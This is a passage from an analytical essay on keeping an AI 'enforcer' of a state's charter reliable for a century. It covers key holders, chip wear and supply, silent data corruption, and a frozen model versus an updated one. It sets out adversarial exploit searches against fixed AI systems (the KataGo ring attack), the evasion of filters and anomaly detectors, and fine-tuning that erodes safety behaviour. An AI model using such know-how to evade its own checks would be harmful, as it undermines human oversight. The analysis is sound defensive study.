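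Suppose instead that the charter state's president appoints all nine holders for nine-year terms, with one seat opening each year. A president would have chosen five of the nine after five years, and seven of them after seven years. One who stayed for 30 years would have filled every seat at least three times. The scheme would still reject any update with too few signatures, but the president could get enough signatures whenever he liked.

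Several vacancies can also open within a short time. Franklin Roosevelt failed in 1937 to enlarge the US Supreme Court, but retirements and deaths then let him appoint five of its nine justices within about two and a half years. Appointees sometimes rule against the person who chose them. In 1974, three of Richard Nixon's four appointees joined the unanimous decision that he had to surrender the White House tapes, and the fourth did not take part. But Nixon could not dismiss them, because they had seats for life. Key holders whom a president can remove, prosecute or decline to reappoint have much less protection.

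The state could let parliament, the courts and the universities each appoint three holders. A threshold of seven would then need at least one holder from each group, since any two groups have only six members. If each share had a 10 per cent chance of being lost between replacements, the risk of lock-out would be about 5 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent for five of nine. Each group could also block a repair by withholding its three signatures. If one party came to control all three groups, it would again control all nine holders. Foreign holders would be harder to capture, but they would give other governments a say in the state's constitution.

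Inspectors could test the holders' independence by occasionally submitting an improper update, with the machines set to discard it, and counting how many holders sign. This would expose holders who approve whatever they are sent. It would reveal less about holders who are loyal to a ruler, since they could reject every improper request except his.

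## Keeping the hardware running and replaced

Even if no ruler can capture the key holders, the enforcer still needs working hardware. Its chips wear out, sometimes produce wrong results before they fail, and come from a handful of companies abroad. A reserve of spares could keep it running through a supply interruption of a decade or so. To last the whole century on hardware like today's, it would need a chip industry that keeps operating and selling to it.

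### How the parts wear out

Chips wear out even though they have no moving parts. In a process called electromigration, electrons push metal atoms along the thin wires until a wire breaks or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire. Electric fields trap charge in the transistors' insulating layers, which slows the transistors and can eventually puncture the insulation. When a chip heats up and cools down, the silicon and the circuit board expand and contract by different amounts, which can crack the solder between them.

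Engineers estimate the typical time before electromigration breaks a wire with Black's equation,

t = A j⁻ⁿ e^(E/kT),

where j is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, and E the energy needed to move a metal atom. A and n are constants that engineers measure for each kind of wire. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, a chip at 75 °C lasts about 2.3 times as long as one at 85 °C. Since n is usually between 1 and 2, halving the current density makes the wire last two to four times as long. The charter state could therefore extend the life of its chips by running them cool and slow, but it would need more of them to issue a million rulings a day.

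The processor heats the stacked memory beside it, and error correction hides the early damage. Each rewrite slightly damages the cells in a solid-state drive, which typically survive a few thousand rewrites. Hard disks depend on motors and bearings. Power supplies contain capacitors that dry out, and cooling systems have pumps that seize and seals that leak. These parts are fairly easy to replace because many companies make them.

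Worn or defective parts can corrupt data without triggering an error report. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers store data safely, describes a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives by the storage company NetApp. The study found over 400,000 cases in which the data no longer matched its checksum, a short value that the system computes to detect errors. The disk controller missed about 30,000 of these, which were found only when the system reread its disks. The enforcer regularly compares each copy with the approved hash, which would catch such errors in the weights.

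### Wrong answers without a warning

Faulty processors can also cause silent data corruption, in which a calculation produces a wrong result without raising an error, so the program continues with the bad value. Error correction does not prevent this because it protects data stored in memory, and the fault occurs in the calculation.

In 2021, Google's engineers reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta's engineers described a core that calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0, when the answer is about 156. A program that used the result to calculate file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out of its output. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives a later figure from Meta of about one affected machine in 1,000. If each of the enforcer's hundred instances ran on its own server, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one server was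 faulty on the first day.

Large training runs have since provided figures on silent data corruption in AI chips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent faults in graphics processors, reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to this corruption, and that Google expected one such event every week or two while training Gemini. It also notes that heavy workloads can activate defects that factory tests missed. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds high temperatures and the large number of devices as causes.

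Six events among 16,384 processors in 54 days is a rate of about 0.25 per cent per processor per year. At that rate, the enforcer's 800 processors, eight for each instance, would have about two events a year, or 200 over the century. This is probably an underestimate, because it counts only the events that Meta's engineers noticed and traced.

The errors that are hardest to notice can also do the most lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits while training two small language models. Errors in the values that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to barely changed its measured performance at the time but left the largest damage at the end of training. Errors in most other places caused a conspicuous jump that later training smoothed out. The team's remedy calculates the sensitive values twice and compares short fingerprints of the results,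 and it uses checks that need less computation elsewhere. On two larger models, it kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the training time.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) objects that the simulated faults in earlier work may not behave like real ones, and it reports on models trained on machines known to be faulty. If a fault made a frozen enforcer calculate wrongly, the enforcer would still start the next case from undamaged weights. The error would carry over only if it had entered the enforcer's memory of past cases. If the enforcer kept learning, the error could become part of the model.

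The state could catch faulty processors by repeating some rulings on another machine. Repeating them on the same machine is less useful because a permanent defect may produce the same mistake twice. Suppose a bad chip corrupts one in 1,000 of an instance's rulings, or ten a day. If the state repeated one ruling in 100, it would find the fault after about ten days on average, by which time the instance would have issued about a hundred corrupted rulings.

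### A failure rate from Llama 3

Meta's record of the same training run gives a rough idea of how often the chips themselves break. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, one every three hours. Meta's engineers attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, which makes 220 with the 72 memory failures mentioned earlier. Over those 54 days the 16,384 GPUs accumulated

16,384 × 54 / 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years,

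so the rate was 220/2,424, or about 9 per cent per GPU per year.

Many of these interruptions did not destroy a chip, since a GPU with a memory error often works again after a reset. The 9 per cent figure is therefore an upper bound on permanent failures among the recorded interruptions, and the true figure could be 3 per cent or less. But a 54-day run on fairly new chips does not show how they fail in their twelfth year, when wear begins to matter. The table therefore combines a constant rate of random failure with a fixed age at which every surviving chip wears out. It shows the approximate number of replacements needed to keep 1,000 accelerators running for a century, enough for the enforcer's 800 and some for testing and repairs.

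| Random failures per year | Chips never wear out | Chips wear out at 20 years | Chips wear out at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| 9% | 9,000 | 11,000 | 15,000 |

If chips wear out at ten years, cutting random failures by two thirds saves only about a quarter of the replacements. The state would do better to find out how long its chips last than to measure their early failures precisely.

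### Why a stockpile does not last a century

Buying all 15,000 spare accelerators in the first year would cost $600 million at $40,000 each, but the main obstacle is that spares deteriorate even in storage. Moisture gets into the packaging, solder and connectors corrode, and capacitors degrade. The memory that holds a device's firmware slowly loses its charge, and makers commonly promise only ten to twenty years of data retention.

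If a fraction s of the stored chips spoils each year, the state has to store 90eˢᵗ chips at the start to have 90 good ones in year t. Adding this up over the century gives the initial stock needed for a failure rate of 9 per cent, even if the chips never wore out in use:

- with no spoilage, 9,000 chips
- at 1 per cent a year, about 15,500
- at 2 per cent a year, about 29,000
- at 5 per cent a year, about 265,000

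Nobody knows which rate is right. Chips with high-bandwidth memory first went on sale in 2015, so none has spent 12 years on a shelf. Spares from the same factory batches might also share a defect and spoil at about the same time, so a larger stock would not help in that case. A spare that still worked in the fortieth year might carry an attestation key that someone could by then forge.

A rolling reserve is more realistic. The state would buy a new generation of chips every ten years or so, move the enforcer's software to it, and keep enough spares to last through the next interruption in supply. At 90 failures a year, about 1,000 spares would cover ten years without deliveries. But the state would need a willing supplier at least ten times during the century.

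### The supply chain behind one chip

Companies that sell AI chips usually only design them. NVIDIA, the largest designer, has its most advanced chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with few rivals at that level. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and ASML, a Dutch company, has been their only commercial supplier. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all high-bandwidth memory.

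The supply chain has more bottlenecks further upstream. Japanese companies dominate the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print patterns on silicon. In 2019, during a diplomatic dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of these and two other chemicals to South Korea. In 2024 a hurricane interrupted mining at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which produces most of the world's purest quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon.

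The charter state could not easily build this chain itself. At 15,000 replacements a century, it needs 150 chips a year. A standard silicon wafer holds about 60 large chips, so even if half were defective, five wafers a year would be enough. Large factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month and pay for themselves only at that scale. The enforcer therefore depends on demand for advanced chips from the rest of the economy. If the industry moved to a different kind of computer, the state would have to follow it.

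Electricity is the easiest supply to secure. Including cooling, the 800 processors might draw about 2 megawatts, which a small hydroelectric station could provide. The state would still need spare transformers and switchgear at each site.

### Smaller models and simpler machines

The state could reduce its dependence by choosing a model that runs on older chips. If the enforcer had 10 billion weights instead of 500 billion, each token would take about a fiftieth of the arithmetic, so a chip 50 times slower could produce text at the same speed. The weights would fill 20 gigabytes instead of a terabyte. Many more countries have factories for older chips, and several companies sell the lithography machines those factories need. A medium-sized state might be able to keep such a factory running, though it would probably still import chemicals and machine parts.

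A smaller model will usually make more mistakes, especially on cases as unusual as the repair drones. The state also has to choose between the models at the beginning, because examiners have to approve each one separately. If it approved only the large model and switched to the small one in an emergency, it would be changing its enforcer at a very bad time.

Some simple machines have run for decades without any replacement parts. NASA launched the two Voyager spacecraft in 1977, and both were still sending back data 48 years later. Their computers are slow, use little power and have backups. In November 2023, Voyager 1 began to send unreadable data. Engineers traced the fault to a chip that held a small part of one computer's memory, and over several months they moved the affected code to other parts of the memory.

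This is encouraging about hardware but less so about autonomy, because the spacecraft depended on people who still understood its code after almost half a century. A Voyager's computers also have only about 70 kilobytes of memory in total. The enforcer's weights are some 14 million times larger, and even the small model would be nearly 300,000 times larger.

### Engineers and foreign suppliers

*The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes this kind of dependence in dictatorships. Dictators have always needed officials, police and censors, and the most capable of these are the most dangerous if they turn against the ruler. A ruler can use AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them altogether, but someone has to build, maintain and retrain the AI. The ruler then depends on a few engineers whose work he cannot judge at all, instead of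 many officials whose work he could roughly judge.

These engineers have been called digital praetorians, after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes deposed them. They can act against a ruler without rebelling openly, by deciding which warnings reach the palace, changing who gets flagged for arrest, or delaying an alert by a few hours. Governments already make some effort to keep such people. When computer specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

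The technicians who maintain the charter enforcer could betray it, as the Praetorian Guard betrayed Roman emperors. Attestation and shared keys would stop them from changing the weights, but not from reporting a healthy machine as broken, delaying repairs at one site, or ordering spares from a supplier who had bribed them. Losing two sites would leave the hundred instances without a quorum. The state could rotate the technicians, have foreign inspectors watch their work, and train more people than it needs. But to keep training people for a century, it would need a pool of specialists with other work to do, much as it needs a chip industry with other customers.

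Most governments would also depend on foreigners, because they cannot build advanced AI systems or chips themselves. A supplier's government can act quickly, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the suspension also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, as Schneier explained, so it shut off access for everyone.

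CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and that it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the episode the first major use of US export-control law against AI models rather than chips. In return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards and releases for future models.

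A government that rented its enforcer from Anthropic would have had no enforcer for 18 days. The charter state holds its own weights, so a similar order would not have stopped its enforcer. An order against chips and spare parts would take effect more slowly. The table shows how many of the hundred instances could still run if deliveries stopped when the state had 1,000 working accelerators, including reserves, and no more wore out.

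| Years without deliveries | Instances left at 3% failures a year | Instances left at 9% failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 92 | 50 |
| 25 | 59 | 13 |
| 50 | 27 | 1 |

Owning the machines would therefore give the state years to negotiate or find another supplier. The state would have much less time if the supplier's government also had the chips' certificates revoked, because foreign inspectors would then reject the machines' reports.

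### Machines that maintain themselves

The main reply to these problems is that AI would eventually do the maintenance itself. If human-level AI exists, as *AGI and Lock-in* assumes, an institution could automate everything it needs to survive, and AI systems would replace the human staff who might otherwise turn against it. They would diagnose faults, fit new parts, run the factories and design the next generation of chips. Unlike human engineers, they could be copied, tested thoroughly before being given work, and reset often.

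The assumption covers physical work as well as computer work. To fix a coolant leak or run a quartz mine, the AI would need robots, and the robots would wear out and need parts of their own. The institution would have to control every step of the supply chain, or trade securely for what it did not control. A dominant institution that governs most of the world's economy would have mines, chemical plants and factories within its borders. The charter state would not, and it could not replace its chips if nobody would sell it new ones, however skilled its robot technicians were.

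Automated maintenance also increases the number of systems whose goals must stay constant. If the AI technicians shared the enforcer's weights, a flaw in the model could affect both the rulings and the repairs. If they used other weights, the state would have to examine and preserve a second set of goals, and the technicians would have physical access to the enforcer's hardware. The reply is strongest for the institution that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, in which AI systems already do almost everything and supervise one another. It is weak for a state that installs an enforcer in the 2020s or 2030s and hopes that self-maintaining machines will become available before its suppliers leave.

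Even if the hardware is perfectly maintained, people might still have to carry out the rulings. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, distinguishes surveillance from enforcement and points out that the people a regime relies on for coercion can shirk, defect or disobey. If the charter state's police stopped obeying the enforcer, its rulings would not be carried out even though its hardware still worked.

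### Natural disasters

Natural disasters look like a small risk for an AI institution that spans the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in 10,000 chance that a natural disaster causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes can become global catastrophes mainly because they throw up enough dust to block the sun for years, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems do not need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

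The estimate alone would not support a claim about millions of years, because at one event per 10,000 centuries there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one within a million years. The argument therefore depends on the institution surviving disasters that humanity would not survive. To do so, it has to spread its information and everything it needs for rebuilding across the Earth, and later beyond it. A copy of the weights in every country would not be enough if all the chip factories were in one region.

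The charter state's five sites are all in one country. If each had a 1 per cent chance every year of a fire, flood or earthquake that destroyed its machines, the state would expect five such losses over the century, totalling about 1,000 accelerators. That is a modest addition to the thousands it would replace anyway. An event that hit all five sites at once, such as a solar storm, would be worse. A solar storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, and a stronger one could damage large transformers across a continent.

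A distant disaster could do as much harm as a local one, because an earthquake in Taiwan might delay every delivery for a year or more. A pandemic could also prevent repairs, because the charter state would need technicians at five sites, and some of them would have to be well enough to install the spare parts. *AGI and Lock-in* sets pandemics aside because AI does not run on biological hardware and the AI civilisation it describes would not need people.

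## Keeping the weights fixed while opponents and the world change

Even with a century's supply of working chips, the state has to decide whether the model it runs in the ninetieth year should still be the one it approved in the first. The simplest choice is a frozen model, whose weights never change after approval. Inspectors can check it easily, but opponents can study it for as long as it runs, and its training data becomes more out of date every year.

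### What freezing protects

Test results stay valid as long as the weights stay the same and later machines calculate the same way. If the enforcer gets three million test cases right in its first year, examiners can still rely on that result in its fiftieth. New weights would need a new test, which would occupy all hundred instances for three days. A state that updated its enforcer every week would use over 40 per cent of its capacity on testing.

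Knowledge about a frozen model also accumulates. A flaw that examiners find in the thirtieth year has been there from the start, so they can search the record for old rulings that it affected.

The hash in the charter also stays valid for the whole term, so the neighbours never have to judge whether a new version is acceptable.

Freezing the weights also removes the main way an enforcer's goals could shift. Further training cannot accidentally teach it bad behavior, and no insider can use an update to plant a secret loyalty. An instance can still drift because of its prompt or memory, but the state can always replace it with the original.

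### A target that stays still

Opponents will look for an exploit, an input that reliably makes the enforcer rule the wrong way. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q is one in a billion and opponents make a million attempts a day. The chance that they have a working exploit is 0.1 per cent after one day and passes 50 per cent after about 693 days. Over the century they could expect about 36 successes. Each exploit would probably work on all hundred instances, since they share the same weights.

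If the state replaced the model every 30 days, opponents would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding an exploit within each cycle. Over the century they would find about as many exploits as before, but each would stop working at the next replacement, so they would have a working exploit only about 1.5 per cent of the time. With frozen weights, opponents would find their first exploit after about 1,000 days on average and could use it for the remaining 97 years. The comparison assumes that every replacement removes the flaw and that opponents must then restart their search.

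A constant q is a simplification, because attackers learn from near misses and improve. But q might be zero for some rulings. If no possible filing could make the enforcer approve a coup, more attempts wouldn't help. Nobody knows how to prove that q is zero for a large model, and the UK's AI Security Institute has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested, although some took much more effort than others.

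Opponents could hardly make a million attempts a day through the courts, because that would equal the enforcer's entire caseload. With a copy of the weights, they could make that many in private, using about as much computing power as the state's fleet.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is a well-documented case of a strong, fixed system facing a determined attacker. In Go, two players surround territory with stones. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best human players.

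In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. They assumed that KataGo's weights stayed fixed and that an attacker could run its network on any position but could not read the weights. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves.

Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. KataGo stayed about as strong as before, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

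When the researchers repeated the attack against this protected version, they got a different adversary, which lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, this adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the protected version and 97.3 per cent against the ordinary one. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a high-end home computer.

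The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured its ring of stones.

One author, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, he or she won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The author also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

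KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Finding and training the ring attack took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Similarly, the charter enforcer could handle ordinary cases well for years and pass every test drawn from them, yet still have a flaw that a systematic search would find.

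### Training the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new network, even when the network examined only 32 positions per move. After the researchers trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of games against a network examining 4,096 positions per move.

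Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table begins with the 2023 result and shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each defence.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
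| The same plus positions from later attacks, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on, but the final adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computing power as KataGo, still beat the final KataGo in 42 per cent of games. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions, that adversary won only 4 per cent, so the training did make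 KataGo harder to attack.

The last row shows a test of an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo's type of network works outwards from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never played it, and 78 per cent to a retrained one. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents that misjudge rings in the same way may never learn that its judgement is wrong.

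They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. The adversary won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result shows better resistance to a known attack. An adversary trained against the combined network might do better.

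The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Volunteers have kept training KataGo, and their project site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. The experiments cannot show how well the newer networks resist a new adversary.

Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but none of their three defences withstood a newly trained adversary. This weakens the case for replacing the charter enforcer every 30 days. Successive versions of KataGo shared the same flaw, and so did programs built by other teams. If each replacement were only a lightly retrained copy of the last, opponents might be able to adapt their old exploit instead of starting again.

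Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other ways Go should favour the defender, since the number of legal moves each turn is limited and KataGo is far better than any human. An enforcer, by contrast, has to process whatever lawyers write, on subjects where its judgement may be no better than theirs.

### Falling behind the world

A frozen model also becomes outdated even without opponents. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that machine-learning models, including large ones such as GPT-4 and Gemini, become less accurate on data from after their training period. It adds that such models are too expensive to retrain often.

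*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) gives a way to measure how fast a model's performance declines as its training text ages. Researchers train models on text from different periods, test them all on text from one period, and compare each score with that of the model trained on text from the test period. A line fitted to the differences gives the average loss for each period of age. If the charter enforcer lost a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy a year, a rate invented for illustration, its wrong rulings would rise by 1,000 a day each year, and by the fiftieth year it would issue 50,000 more a day than at the start. No language model has existed long enough for anyone to check whether the loss stays linear for decades.

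Many studies of this kind compare old and new models on a single recent test. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that such a test can show only whether training on newer data helps, not that the old model has deteriorated, which requires testing the same model on several later periods. The charter state could test for deterioration, since it would have one unchanging model and a record of cases from every year. However, people would have to decide the correct answers, and they might not always agree.

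Accuracy probably falls fastest where people respond to the model. Spammers reword their messages when a filter starts to block them, and fraudsters change the size and timing of their payments. Malware detectors face the same problem. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports that detectors trained on data from July and early August caught only 60 to 75 per cent of malicious files in test weeks in October, while detectors trained on September's data caught more than 95 per cent. The decline was uneven, and even the old detectors caught more than 80 per cent in one week at the end of November.

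Much of the enforcer's work would change more slowly. Deciding whether the police held someone for a month without charge is much the same task in any decade. New technologies and words that change their meaning would cause problems. In 1926 a computer was usually a person employed to do calculations. An enforcer that had learned English from the texts of that time might read a modern law on "computer records" as a law about personnel files.

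The state can deal with some of this without changing the weights by adding explanations to the case file, such as a dictionary of new terms or a description of what repair drones do. But whoever writes these explanations can influence the rulings. An entry describing the drone fleet as maintenance equipment might settle whether it counts as a private army. The state would have to approve entries as carefully as it approves changes to the system prompt, and by the ninetieth year a simple case might need a hundred entries.

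Ageing equipment can also distort the data the model receives. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to managing machine-learning projects, notes that sensors become noisier or fail, and that a model not warned of this would make false predictions from the bad data. If the enforcer ruled on evidence from police cameras, the state would have to maintain the cameras as well as the chips.

### Secret weights and limited filings

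The state could reduce the number of attempts by keeping the weights secret, because opponents would have to test their ideas through real filings. If they made 1,000 hostile filings a day instead of a million private attempts, and q were still one in a billion, their chance of finding an exploit during the century would fall from near certainty to about 3.6 per cent.

But the weights would have to stay secret for a hundred years, and even a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year would make a leak more likely than not over that time. A state can replace a stolen key, but replacing stolen weights would mean giving up the frozen model. Secrecy also conflicts with giving copies to foreign inspectors or outside archives.

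Opponents may also be able to practise on a different model. Wang and colleagues' adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Their expert learned the strategy from the game records alone and beat other programs with it. The researchers warn that someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it against a closed one. The charter state should therefore avoid building its enforcer from a publicly available model. Even then, opponents could train an imitation on the enforcer's published rulings.

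The state could slow the search further by capping the number of complaints each person may file or by charging a fee. But a well-funded opponent could recruit thousands of people to file on its behalf, and the limits would also keep out citizens with genuine complaints. The police and ministries file so many cases that they would need much higher limits, and these would give a corrupt official inside one of them more chances to experiment.

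### Updatable filters

A filter is separate software that rejects or alters certain inputs or rulings. The state can update it after each attack without changing the enforcer's weights or their hash. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early worked this way. It completely defeated the first adversary and barely weakened KataGo, but it did nothing against the ring attack.

Such a filter protects only against exploits that someone has noticed. A successful exploit might produce a ruling that looks reasonable, and if opponents first used it on the day of a coup, the state would have no earlier example to learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, defences that change while an attacker is still learning. These might, for example, respond to a long series of similar inputs.

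An official who can update the filter can also control the enforcer, by blocking complaints against the government so that the frozen model never processes them. The state could require as many approvals for a new filter as for new weights, but then it would respond more slowly to attacks. One compromise is to let a small group add a filter that expires after a few days unless the larger group confirms it. Every blocked filing should also go on a public list, so that people can see whose complaints the filter rejects.

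### Detecting unusual inputs

The state could use software that flags any filing unlike those in the enforcer's tests, instead of looking for known exploits, and sends it to human judges. But hostile filings are rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose ten of the million filings a day are hostile, and the detector catches 99 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary filings. It would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about ten would be real. If it flagged only one ordinary filing in 10,000, it would raise about 110 alarms a day, which a small court could handle, but a detector that flags so few filings would probably miss more of the hostile ones.

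The enforcer's own confidence may be a poor guide to which filings are unusual, since KataGo predicted almost certain victory until the last moment. KataGo's internal calculations were more informative. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one that differed by a single stone and had no ring, and they found clear differences in a few parts of the network. A detector could look for such differences, but the researchers knew which positions to compare only because their adversary had already found the weakness.

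As the world moves away from the model's training data, more ordinary filings would also look unusual. By the fiftieth year, courts might routinely hear cases about repair drones that are unlike anything in the first year's tests, so the detector would send far more filings to human judges. The state could recalibrate the detector on recent cases without changing the enforcer. However, those cases would include any successful attacks that nobody had noticed, and the recalibrated detector would treat them as normal.

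## Updating the model without changing its goals

A frozen enforcer gradually needs more dictionary entries, filters and human judges, so the state might prefer to let it learn. This would keep its knowledge current but could also change its goals. Researchers have seen models lose safe behaviour after training on harmless material, and nobody has a test that could confirm an enforcer's goals stay the same through thousands of successive updates.

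### Three routes of change

The state could train the model on recent laws and cases, but the new weights would not match the hash in the charter, and examiners would have to approve each version.

It could instead leave the weights alone and let each instance keep notes on past cases, which it reads before each new ruling. Inspecting the weights would then reveal no change, even if the notes had changed the rulings.

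The state could also replace the enforcer with a successor, a different model that the old enforcer may have helped to build.

Some systems change in several ways at once. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines AI agents that improve themselves as they work, by retraining the model, saving memories, collecting tools or rearranging the steps of a task. Tools alone can introduce flaws. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76 per cent of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93 per cent of the time. Even if the charter state approves a fixed list of tools, it cannot approve in advance what an enforcer will learn.

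### Goals in a file of their own

*AGI and Lock-in* considers two ways an AI system might hold its goals. They could be separate from the rest of its knowledge, for example as an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The system could then learn any number of facts without changing the formula. Alternatively, its goals could be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, as human values seem to be. Learning changes those same patterns, so it is hard to be confident that it would never change the goals.

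A reader asked whether storing an AI's goals separately from its knowledge would make lock-in the default, with no need for the elaborate institution the paper describes. One of the authors largely agreed, since an institution could preserve such a "values file" with enough copies and error correction, which would make most of the paper's discussion of drift irrelevant. The author had mostly been assuming that goals and knowledge are mixed together.

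If the charter enforcer had a values file, the state could fix the file's hash in the charter and update everything else weekly. Today's language models have no such file. Training can adjust any weight, and each weight may contribute to many abilities.

### When the concepts change

Even a perfectly preserved values file would depend on concepts stored elsewhere. In 2011 Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when those concepts are replaced. A system's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world, and its goal may be a score for each state. If the system adopts a better model with different states, its old goal doesn't assign them scores, so the system cannot plan until it finds a way to carry the old scores over.

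Suppose the values file gives a very low score to any state of the world in which a company commands armed guards, and the enforcer's newer world model also contains the repair drones. De Blanc suggested finding a translation between the old and new models that makes their predictions as similar as possible, then using it to transfer the scores. The translation might match the drones with guards, because both can stop the police, or with plumbers, because the drones spend nearly all their time on repairs. The ban on armed guards covers the drones only in the first case. De Blanc tried his method only on tiny models and argued that a well-defined procedure was still needed.

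One reply is that people go through such changes without losing their goals. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still wants a table to eat at. A language model learns the word "army" from many examples, so it may extend the word to new cases more smoothly than a system with a fixed list of states.

But people also disagree about how to extend a concept. In 1928 the US Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone without entering the building was not a "search" under the Constitution. In 1967 it ruled that such eavesdropping could be one. The text had not changed, and lawyers can still argue about which ruling was more faithful to it. An enforcer that changed its mind in the same way might have drifted, or it might have corrected a mistake.

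### Training on harmless data

Neural networks easily forget what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, then taught it to add two. After a single round of the second lesson, it could no longer add one properly. The same connections store both lessons, and nothing in the new training preserves the old one. A common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. For the enforcer, this would mean including cases from its original training in every update.

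Safety behaviour can disappear in the same way. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained two chatbots on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers that contained nothing intentionally harmful, then sent them harmful requests. The share of these requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from about 5 to 32 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1 to 16 per cent for a small version of Llama 2.

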